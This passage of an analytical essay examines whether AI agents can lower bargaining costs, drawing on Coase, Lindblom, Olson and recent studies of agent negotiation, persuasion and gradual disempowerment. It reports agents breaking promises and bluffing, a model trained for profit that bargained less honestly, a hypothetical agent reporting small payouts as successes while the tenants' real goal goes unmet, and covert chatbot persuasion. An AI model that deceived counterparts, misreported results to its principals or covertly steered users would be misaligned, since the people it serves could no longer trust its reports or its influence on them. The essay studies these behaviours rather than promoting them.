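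Agents may also make agreements easier to enforce. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to cross a board of coloured squares. Each move required a chip matching the square's colour, and each agent had chips of mostly one colour, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise each other chips for later moves, but broke about a third of those promises. When they could write contracts that a program carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language worked less well. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 46% of games with ordinary-language contracts, compared with 61% with no contract. The agents seem to have relied on what the contract covered and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

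A program could carry out the builder's contract. A microphone on the street could record the noise every evening, and the program could release the payments.

### How many combinations there are

Some negotiations remain impossible even when bargaining costs little. Suppose all forty owners on the street want to renovate, and each could start in spring, summer or autumn. Each owner's choice affects all the others through noise, blocked parking and shared scaffolding.

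Planning all the renovations together would be what Scharpf and Mohr call positive coordination. With N parties and S options each, it requires comparing Sᴺ combinations and settling a fair division between each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of parties. The table assumes three options per party and a computer that compares a billion combinations a second.

| Parties | Combinations | Pairs | Time to compare all combinations |
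|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,561 | 28 | 7 millionths of a second |
| 26 | 2.5 trillion | 325 | 42 minutes |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 780 | 385 years |

Eight ministries would have struggled with the case in the first row, which an agent could finish almost instantly. But each extra party triples the work. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle the forty owners in under five months, but it would need about 280 years for forty-six. The agents would still have to know how much each owner would like every one of those schedules.

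Krier could reply that real streets are simpler than this. If each renovation disturbed only the house next door, a program could go down the street house by house and find the best schedule after about 350 calculations. That is a good reply wherever people affect only a few others, as in many everyday conflicts.

When each owner's choice affects all the others, the agents need shortcuts. They could consider only changes by three owners at a time. There are 9,880 possible groups of three, with 27 combinations each, so a computer could check them all in well under a second. These groups resemble the small coalitions that did well in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation when they needed outsiders' consent and could pay for it. But those coalitions had five or six outsiders to satisfy, and a group of three on this street would have 37. Agents make the search much faster, but they still need rules of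 thumb, small coalitions and vetoes, as Lindblom's partisans did.

### Finding out what people want

The nurse's agent can't bargain without information about how much she values her sleep, and she may not know that herself. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do better where preferences are simple. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors about each can together lead the agent to choose the wrong house.

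The economist David Rothschild defends the agents in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on that paper. He argues that an agent often fails to find out what its owner wants because the owner's wishes are vague or still changing, and that a good agent could help the owner work them out. He also thinks critics should compare agents with people instead of with an all-knowing ideal. Lindblom defended muddling through in the same way, and the defence works here because the council banned evening work without consulting the nurse.

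If bargaining took little effort, the households could also start small, agreeing to one week of noise to see how they slept. But by the second week the builder would have hired an evening crew, so any household could raise its price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The builder would want to fix the later prices in advance, but then the nurse couldn't ask for more if the first week was worse than she expected.

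Agents could also make the same mistake. If forty agents made separate errors in judging their owners, the errors would partly cancel out. If they all ran on one model that valued a quiet evening at half what it was worth to their owners, the builder would pay $20,000 for $40,000 of harm, and every agent would report a successful deal.

### Bluffing

Exaggerated claims can prevent a worthwhile deal, as they could in Scharpf and Mohr's four-player game. If each of the forty households adds $600 to its claim, the claims total $64,000 and the builder gives up.

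Agents bluff when they bargain. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had agents haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. An AI judge scored their honesty from 0 for outright lies, through 1 for misleading but technically true statements, to 4 for helping the other side even at their own expense. When only one agent knew both sides' price limits, that agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The pairs still reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations.

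This is encouraging for two people haggling over rice. But in the experiment there was always a price that would have suited both sides, and the builder needs forty agreements at once. If each agreement had an independent 97.5% chance of success, all forty would succeed only about 36% of the time.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model to earn more from its deals. It began to bargain harder and less honestly. Giving both buyer and seller the same training led to fewer deals and lower total gains. A company selling negotiating agents would have an obvious reason to train them this way.

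Letting all the agents see the true values and costs doesn't reliably improve bargaining. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, three buyers and three sellers each named a price once. When agents knew only who valued the goods most and whose costs were lowest, those running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew the exact values and costs, this fell to 64.1%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and good trades failed. In a different game, where two agents swapped ten kinds of goods, exact figures helped nine of the ten models tested, presumably because good swaps were harder to find. The agents came close to the best result with a small central coordinator, a mediator that knew everything and proposed a deal that either side could refuse.

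Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with bluffing. Each household privately tells a program the least it would accept, and the program makes the builder one offer for the whole street. If the deal goes through, everyone gets the same price, so Krier thinks nobody gains by exaggerating. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the general idea some support. It found that rules that make honesty the best policy work even better with AI agents than with people, and that agents expose the weaknesses of rules without this property.

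On this street, however, if Krier's club requires everyone to agree and pays everyone the same price, that price has to be the nurse's $7,000. The total for forty households is $280,000, so the builder turns down a deal worth making. If the club pays each household what it asked for, households again have a reason to exaggerate. The club could instead pay by distance from the site, which nobody can lie about, but then the nurse gets no more than the heavy sleeper next door.

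The problem extends beyond Krier's design. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private price limits, and it isn't certain that a deal would suit both, no voluntary procedure can give both sides reason to be honest and also guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. This result holds however much computing power the agents have.

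Making complaints effortless also weakens a useful signal. One reader commented under Krier's essay that some transaction costs are useful because people who bear them show how much they care. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where AI makes it so easy to write a tailored application that employers can't tell who really wants the job. Going to a council meeting on a wet night is much stronger evidence that a neighbour cares about the noise than forty automatic objections.

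### Holding out

Suppose 39 households have signed and the nurse knows it. The builder still stands to gain $20,000, so the nurse could ask for $27,000 instead of $7,000.

Krier proposes charging people a share of whatever price they claim. With a 5% fee, bluffing by an extra $20,000 would cost a nurse another $1,000, so the bluff would be worth trying if she thought it had more than a 5% chance of working. A higher fee would deter more bluffs, but it would also charge an honest nurse more for saying how much she values her sleep.

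He also suggests that people who block a project should compensate those who lose by it, such as families waiting for the new homes. This would discourage holdouts, but it would also make people pay to use their right to refuse, which is a large change for the sake of solving a bargaining problem.

When a group has to pay instead of being paid, some members may contribute nothing and rely on the others. If the builder had the right to make noise and the harm were $80,000, the households would gain by raising $60,000 to stop it, but each would do best if the other 39 paid. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds this obstacle among firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm gains from its own automation, but the workers it lays off have less to spend at all the firms. The paper argues that negotiation would not help even if it cost nothing, because every firm would still do better by automating,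 no matter what the others did, and no firm could check how much its rivals had automated. It adds that Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

### Who starts with the right

The theorem's prediction that the builder works late under either rule depends on the households having enough money. Suppose they would want $70,000 to put up with the noise but could raise only $45,000 to stop it. If they have a right to quiet, the builder's $60,000 is too little to get their consent, and the evenings stay quiet. If the builder has a right to make noise, the households' $45,000 is too little to stop the work. The two rules would lead to opposite results even if agents negotiated perfectly.

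Krier accepts this and calls the choice of starting rights constitutional. He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them, with agents helping citizens take part. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means politics has to settle the most valuable question, who starts with which rights, before the bargaining starts.

An unequal start also affects what agents agree on. On some of Wyse and colleagues' boards, one player could finish alone and the other couldn't. Without contracts, none of the six models, all fairly old or small by now, ever left both players better off than if they had not dealt with each other. Contracts to pay for particular squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. But when the contracts divided points instead, 39% of them promised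 points to only one player. The form of contract on offer can therefore matter as much as the agents' skill, and so can the quality of the agent each person can afford.

### The neighbours nobody invited

Suppose the households on the street report honestly, nobody holds out, and the builder pays $40,000. But the noise also carries across a railway line to twelve flats, where it does $25,000 of harm. The total harm is $65,000, and the deal leaves the town $5,000 worse off even though everyone involved signed it willingly.

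Krier replies that agents could give the people in the flats a voice by noticing the noise, finding one another and making a joint claim before the work began. This would improve on the present, when twelve strangers would probably never meet. The residents would need agents that work for them and a right to be heard. Shahidi and colleagues warn that many agents will belong to the platforms where people trade, and may steer users towards what suits the platform. Rothschild adds that platforms could protect their power by restricting which agents can talk to one another.

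Scharpf and Mohr thought that negotiating groups were even more likely than individuals to ignore outsiders, because the members already found it hard to agree among themselves. Agents make that difficulty a much weaker reason for ignoring outsiders. Including the twelve flats would cost the builder only another $60, but their $25,000 in claims would end the deal, so the builder has good reason to leave them out unless somebody else decides who is invited.

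## Whose interests count, and what changes when agents speak for people

The builder could leave out the twelve flats because nobody spoke for them. In 1959 Lindblom claimed that almost every interest has its watchdog, which implies that such neglect is rare or soon put right. He claimed only that the watchdogs together often took account of more of a society's values than any planner could, not that each one was strong enough.

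### Interests too widely shared to organise

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many interests have no watchdog. Suppose a limit on sugar imports costs each of 100 million households $20 a year and earns each of 4,000 growers an extra $300,000. The households lose $2 billion and the growers gain $1.2 billion, so the limit fails Kaldor's test. But a household that spends $50 and an evening lobbying against it can save at most $20 a year, and will save the same $20 if other people do the lobbying. A grower who gives $10,000 to a growers' association is protecting $300,000 a year. This is why the growers, but not the households, have a lobbying office in the capital.

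Olson concluded that large groups organise mainly when they can make members pay or offer them something outsiders don't get, such as a union's insurance scheme. That fits several of the watchdogs in Lindblom's example of income distribution, including unions and farm groups. It fits less well with the environmental and consumer groups that grew in America after 1965, often because foundations and rich donors paid for them. Those groups guard widely shared interests, though the donors have a large say in which ones.

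Lindblom argued that a few attentive people might protect everyone else. In a 2000 interview that appears in Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he recalled economics students who objected that their parents never looked at the price of lettuce. He would answer that sellers stay under pressure if about 5% of shoppers do look. He hoped that a similarly small group of active citizens could improve a democracy, but admitted he might be "far too optimistic".

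A few attentive customers can keep a price low for everybody. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a week, each buys a lettuce, and the shop makes $20 on each customer's whole basket. If it adds 20 cents to the price of lettuce, the 950 inattentive customers bring in another $190. But if the other 50 take their whole week's shopping elsewhere, the shop loses $1,000, so it keeps lettuce cheap.

This protection depends on the shop charging everyone the same price. If careful customers send agents to compare prices, and the shop's software can recognise the agents, it can offer the agents the old price and charge everyone else 20 cents more. The shop then gains $190 and loses no customers, and the careful 5% protect only themselves.

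### The privileged position of business

According to Social Science Works, Lindblom suggested in the 1960s that if one group gained an unusual advantage, others would usually organise to restore the balance. *Politics and Markets* (1977) abandons this idea. Companies have more money, better organisation and better contacts than other groups, but Lindblom thought the government's dependence on them mattered more. A government loses votes when unemployment is high, and in a market economy it can't order a company to build a factory, so it has to give the company a reason to build one. Officials therefore care about what business needs before any lobbyist contacts them.

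Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" describes how markets punish reform automatically. Suppose a state proposes a pollution rule that would add 3% to a chemical company's costs, and the company builds its next plant across the border, along with its 800 jobs. The company punishes the government just by looking after its own finances, even if nobody on its board makes a threat or has an opinion about the rule. Teachers who dislike a law have to hold a ballot, strike and lose pay to put pressure on the government.

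This complicates Lindblom's list of twelve methods. The company uses only parametric adjustment, but the government learns to avoid such rules, so the result is much like a veto.

The size of this privilege is open to dispute. Businesses often want opposite things, as sugar growers and sweet manufacturers do, and some, such as copper mines, can't move to another state. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that the political power of American business rises and falls. Business lost many fights over environmental and consumer protection around 1970, when the economy seemed secure. This suggests that its privilege depends on how worried voters are about their jobs, and is substantial but weaker than the prison comparison implies.

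Lindblom ended the 1977 book by suggesting that a government could buy out this "business veto" by guaranteeing companies' profits in return for more control of their decisions, as the American government did with weapons manufacturers. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, agreed that weapons manufacturers accepted a great deal of control, but pointed out that many of them had no other customer. A company that sells to the public can refuse. Lindblom had written that managers enjoy running a business more than they enjoy the money, and McNaugher concluded that, if so, their consent would be very expensive. The government would also need a "parallel hierarchy" of officials to check every firm's costs and choices. AI might now do much of that checking cheaply, but the government would still have to pay as much for the managers' consent.

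### Wishes that come from the people in charge

Elections and markets are supposed to let ordinary people control politicians and companies. Lindblom argued in 1977 that this control is partly circular, because politicians and companies shape what people want. If a brewery's advertisements make people want its beer, its sales are poor evidence that it serves its customers. He thought political beliefs, such as respect for hierarchy and suspicion of equality, are shaped in the same way. He didn't suspect a conspiracy, and said in the 2000 interview that the elites end up believing the message too. His drastic remedy was to stop companies from funding campaigns, research and political opinion, arguing that companies don't vote either.

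Circularity is hard to test. A voter who wants lower taxes may have absorbed the idea from advertisements, or may simply want to keep more of their pay. If nobody escapes the message, as Lindblom said, it is also unclear how he could tell which of his own beliefs came from it. It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that people who rarely hear an option discussed are unlikely to demand it.

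In 1979 Lindblom argued that mutual adjustment worked on ordinary questions but was weak or absent on what he called grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and political power and the rights of corporations, because opinion about them was too uniform for anybody to raise them. For example, an American legislature may spend weeks deciding whether a company's tax credit should be 20% or 25%, but it is unlikely to spend an afternoon on whether workers should elect half of the company's board. The idea is workable, since workers in Germany's largest companies have long elected half the members of the supervisory board, but it has no partisans in most American politics.

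An interest that nobody represents is worse off than one with a weak advocate. Shopkeepers who lose a fight over parking can return next year with better figures, but an argument that nobody has made can't be improved and tried again. For the same reason, small steps are poorly suited to correcting mistakes on the grand issues, unless a crisis forces attention onto them, as happens with neglected problems in Jones and Baumgartner's budget studies.

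### Why Lindblom didn't turn to central authority

Critics took these admissions as a reason to prefer a strong central government. Lindblom replied in 1979 that unequal influence shows that a society is unequal, and that a strong central authority may protect inequality just as well. The white government of South Africa, for example, used a powerful state to keep land and votes from most of the population. A fair comparison must also assume that the planner works in the same society as the partisans. If voters punish governments for lost jobs, a central planner will worry about the chemical company's next plant as much as a legislature would.

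He did think that governments should decide who takes part in the bargaining and how strong they are. Social Science Works gives livestock farming as an example. If the bargaining neglects animals and the natural environment, the government should strengthen the groups that speak for them. This is sensible but somewhat awkward, since farmers also influence the government that is supposed to strengthen their opponents.

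Lindblom also separated mutual adjustment from vetoes. Many readers treated the two as the same because they were thinking of Washington, but a veto is just one way to arrange dealings between partisans. Suppose two city councils each want a new tram line, and in both cities the bus company, shopkeepers, unions and residents have views. In the first city, all four groups must sign before work can begin. In the second, they can campaign, publish figures and offer deals, and then five of the nine councillors decide. Both cities have mutual adjustment, but a single objector can stop the tram only in the first.

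The distinction matters for equality because vetoes help whoever likes things as they are. Suppose a bill to end the sugar limit has to pass four committees, and the households have an even chance in each. They will win all four about one time in sixteen, while the growers can block the bill by winning just one. So a critic who blames mutual adjustment for the growers' success may be objecting to the number of committees.

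### How many separate watchdogs there are

An agent could object to the sugar limit on behalf of a household for a few cents, which would remove much of Olson's obstacle, just as agents might spare a household the time and expense of negotiating with a builder. But 100 million such agents would amount to 100 million watchdogs only if they judge independently of one another, they serve the people they speak for, and politicians have some reason to care what those people want.

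It is doubtful that the agents are independent, because most of them may run on a few companies' models. Suppose a city publishes a 900-page plan for a waste incinerator, with a dangerous mistake in one of its tables. Five residents' groups each have an agent read the plan, and each agent has a 70% chance of finding the mistake. The table shows the probability that all five miss it, assuming that agents running on the same model give the same answer.

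| Models used by the five groups | Chance that nobody finds the mistake |
|---|---|
| Five unrelated models | 0.2% |
| Two unrelated models | 9% |
| One model | 30% |

If all five watchdogs use the same model, the city is no safer than with one watchdog. Fifty more groups using that model wouldn't change the figure. This assumes that the same model always responds the same way, which is extreme, since different instructions can lead it to different answers. But the agents in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues came close to this when they all rushed to the same server. Language models may be having a similar effect on public argument. *Argument Collapse* (2026) contends that they flatten long-form public debate.

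A language model is also likely to be weakest where a watchdog is most useful, because it learns statistical patterns and so does best on cases that resemble many others. The political scientist Daniel Berliner has warned that software for analysing public comments is good at finding broad themes but poor at spotting a comment that is both specific and new. If the churchmen in Lindblom's highway example had written in about their empty pews, alongside 10,000 letters about noise and house prices, the software would probably have classed their letter as "other".

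People don't judge independently either. Residents read the same newspaper, and Lindblom thought a whole society could absorb the same one-sided beliefs. Forty agents running on one model may all weigh noise the same way, but they would still learn different facts from their principals, and only one of them would know about the nurse's night shifts. A shared model is therefore a greater threat to the variety of judgement than to the variety of information. Losing that variety of judgement matters most when the principals supply little information of their own, as with a 900-page plan that none of them has read.

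### Whether an agent serves the person it speaks for

A tenants' association asks an agent to deal with the landlord. The members mostly want the lift repaired, but compensation is easier to count, so the agent keeps winning small payments and reports them as successes each month while the lift stays broken.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, helps distinguish this from ordinary delegation. It argues that deferring to an AI becomes a problem when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that aren't really theirs. That would happen to the tenants if the reports wrongly persuaded them that the landlord was treating them well, or that they had wanted money all along.

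The paper also explains why competition might not solve the problem. Teams of people and AI whose work has drifted away from human values could still be faster and more capable than people working alone. A second tenants' association, whose members discuss every letter for two weeks, might get the lift repaired but handle a tenth as many cases as the first. Landlords and courts may come to deal mainly with the first association, and tenants may join it because it wins more often.

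Human representatives are unfaithful to their members too, but a union official who cares too much about money can lose the next election, and the official in the next town may have the opposite fault. If an agent's preference for gains that are easy to count comes from its model, every association using that model has the same fault at once, and members can't fix it by switching to another agent built on the same model.

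The companies that own AI models also have interests of their own. Suppose a legislature considers making AI companies pay for harm their products cause. Citizens ask their agents to explain the bill, and legislators use agents to summarise the letters they receive. Many of those agents would run on models made by the companies the bill would regulate. Those companies might not tilt the answers, but Lindblom's early theory relied on business having opponents who made their arguments without its help.

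### Can AI change what people want?

An agent could also help change its principal's wishes and then serve them perfectly. That would be a new form of circularity, and researchers have been measuring how well AI can change people's wishes since at least 2023.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated how much they agreed with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. The table shows how far the persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

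| Human persuaders | Points of opinion moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more factual claims afterwards, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

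Much of the advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI working for a residents' group could presumably overwhelm a planning officer with good arguments as easily as a developer's AI could, so the technology doesn't obviously favour either side, though it does favour those who have it over those who don't.

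*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the change in people's political views produced by a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

But participants in these experiments had agreed to listen to an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

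They conclude that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Similarly, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of large effects outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If AI persuades mostly by supplying more facts, and the facts are true, some of the opinions it changes will improve.

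If 30% of voters used the same slanted chatbot and each became 1 percentage point more likely to support its side, that side's vote share would rise by 0.3 points, which could decide only a very close referendum.

The eight-week experiment is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could covertly reverse people's opinions. It is less relevant to Lindblom's worry, which was about messages that people hear from school onwards and subjects that never come up at all. The covert chatbot had to argue against a view that its user already held. But a chatbot could keep worker-elected boards off the agenda by leaving them out whenever somebody asks how to make companies fairer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla didn't test for that kind of influence, and it would be hard to detect because the people affected would have no earlier opinion to compare with the new one.

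### What people can withhold

Even an independent and faithful agent needs something to bargain with. The builder paid the households on the noisy street because they could refuse. Unions, taxpayers and voters have influence largely because employers and governments need their work, their money or their consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this leverage in small steps, without any AI system turning hostile or trying to seize power.

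"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and institutions also depend on them. Even a selfish government has a reason to build schools and hospitals if it needs healthy, educated workers. Wages make up about 60% of American national income and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies need people as both workers and customers. The paper suggests that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

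For example, a port might have ten berths, each earning $100,000 a day, with all its dockers in one union. A strike costs the owners $1 million a day, so they listen to the union. Every year they automate one berth, and older dockers retire on good pensions, so nobody loses a job. After eight years a strike stops only two berths and costs $200,000 a day. If the owners can withstand losses below $250,000 a day, the union loses its power in the eighth year, although that step is no bigger than the others and gives the dockers no particular reason to fight it.

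The usual warning signs may also mislead. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but collapse later, before automation is complete. Workers who judge each step by their pay would therefore approve of the early ones. This resembles the lake that stays clear for eight years, except that here the feedback improves before it worsens.

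The same could happen to governments. Most depend on taxes from their citizens' work. States funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, have less need to care what their citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. They also point out that even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order to shoot. A government with automated forces would lose that restraint, so a perfectly faithful agent would be more dangerous here than an unreliable one.

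The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens' judgement, it gains power over what they read. This is a serious difficulty for Lindblom, who counted on one institution to repair the damage done by another. Kulveit and colleagues think the damage may spread from one institution to the next instead.

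*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. AI has improved quickly so far, so the objection is mainly about future progress. But the argument for these scenarios does require AI to replace nearly all human work, since partial replacement can leave a few people with more leverage than before. If the port's automated cranes all depend on twelve technicians, a strike by the twelve costs $1 million a day. This leverage protects the technicians, but it protects the several hundred dockers replaced by the cranes only indirectly.

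Votes are a better reason for hope because they don't depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them more carefully than most other voters. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still taxes its workers and pensioners still have children who work, so neither example shows what happens when hardly anybody's work is needed. I find this answer reasonable, but it leaves their theory without a close historical test. The nearest test is the rentier states, which include both Norway and several dictatorships.

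The all-controlling state in their darker scenario would also have to know a great deal. Governments learn about society from reports and statistics, and the people who supply these have reasons to distort them. In Mao's China, officials exaggerated the harvests, the government took grain based on their figures, and tens of millions starved. An AI reading those reports would have been misled too. When a state punishes dissent, people also learn to hide it, so the state's software has little to learn from. AI may turn out like earlier inventions for organising people, such as markets and bureaucracies, which gave some groups power over others but never worked as smoothly as their enthusiasts or their victims expected.

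Agents could strengthen the public's side of the contest by warning their owners about manipulation, explaining people's legal rights and helping thousands of people act together when none of them has time to organize. That would deal with Olson's collective action problem, but it wouldn't give people leverage they don't already have. A letter has force because its sender can sue, strike, vote or shop elsewhere, no matter who writes it or how well it is argued.

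People may be less willing to consent to a decision their agents negotiated, even if the agents bargained well. Those who lose a vote on a tram line can check the count and campaign for a different council. If a million agents settle the route among themselves overnight, the losers have to trust that their interests were given any weight. They also miss the meetings where people sometimes learn that their neighbours' objections are reasonable.

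Votes still count for now. According to the news site Transformer, campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly in the American midterm elections of November 2026, which is evidence against the idea that the industry's money already decides what voters want. The result is less relevant to the business privilege Lindblom described in 1977, which doesn't depend on winning elections. The new legislators will still want jobs in their districts, and an AI company can still choose where to build its next data centre.

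## Rules that could keep machine-speed adjustment correctable

Legislators, courts, stock exchanges and the companies that run the agents can also set the terms on which agents adjust to one another. Most of the proposed rules are meant to restore something lost at machine speed, such as time to notice a mistake or a way to undo it. All of them have drawbacks, and several work by putting somebody partly in charge.

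### Pauses and batch auctions

The five-second pause during the flash crash stopped everyone at once, which is the simplest way to slow trading. But pauses can also do harm. According to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*, the exchange shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that long ones had kept them from rebalancing their portfolios during a sell-off. Analysts warned that the change might expose investors to bigger price swings.

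A batch auction slows trading on ordinary days as well. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one is offering to sell at $10.00 when news makes the share worth $10.05. The seller rushes to withdraw the offer while the other nine rush to accept it. Chance decides whose message the exchange handles first, so the seller loses nine times out of ten. Firms that post offers therefore charge everybody a wider margin, and every firm has a reason to spend money on being slightly faster.

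Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. The seller in the example would have the whole interval to withdraw its offer. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to bid against one another, so the price would rise to about $10.05 and being first would gain them nothing.

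The best evidence on frequent auctions comes from an exchange that abandoned them. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared its 100 largest shares with Korean ones over nine months. After the switch, firms with open offers lost more to faster traders, and trading costs rose overall. In less frequently traded shares, other costs fell by enough to cancel the rise.

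The switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, and the comparison with Korea may not remove all of the pandemic's effects. In *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), Citadel Securities compared Taiwan with Hong Kong instead and found narrower spreads and more stable prices under continuous trading. As a trading firm, it has a stake in the answer, but the disagreement also suggests that the result depends on which neighbouring market is used for comparison.

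Exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions, because they earn fees on volume, and volume in Taiwan rose after the switch to continuous trading. By 2021 only one American operator had approval for batch auctions, and it planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading. Some traders would lose too. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in these races worldwide, and found that six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

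Batch auctions preserve mutual adjustment, since the exchange sets the timing and nobody decides who trades with whom. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely. But it mostly helps machines keep up with other machines. If people get their reports ten minutes late, a market that clears ten times a second will clear 6,000 times before they can react. Even Taiwan's old market, which cleared every five seconds, would clear 120 times. A market that cleared every ten minutes would suit them, but not someone who had to sell quickly.

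### Waiting before the next model

AI companies use their models to help build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

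The Medicare breach suggests how long people need to identify and confirm a problem. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by day 54, and the Australian agency confirmed the flaw on day 88. If a new model did something similar on the first day of a 90-day wait, both the documentation and the confirmation would come before the model could help build its successor. With a 60-day wait, only OpenAI would know in time.

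The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models, in which case the waits would delay that loss by 84 days in total. By the same calculation, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company on course for disaster should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

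Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and that companies can build it safely. His company's position resembles that of the ten unions whose pay rises pushed up prices, since each does better by carrying on alone even if all would gain from restraint. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also had a benefit, because the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

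David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If audits and assessments cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and five times revenue for a start-up with $10 million.

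The start-up would probably pay nothing, though, because the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary of the plan in *AI*. It would start paying when it became a serious rival, which is when the leaders would most want it to bear those costs. So Sacks has a point about audits, but the wait would most burden whichever company had a much stronger model to hold back. Exempting small companies also leaves a gap, since safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

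Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. That is a reason to prefer a law to promises. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but Congress had not passed a law by early December.

A legal wait would leave most of the companies' mutual adjustment alone, because they would still choose their own research and compete with one another. The rest of Amodei's plan goes further towards central control, because government agencies or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. The wait would be hard to enforce, since it restricts what a company does on its own computers. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work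 inside banks.

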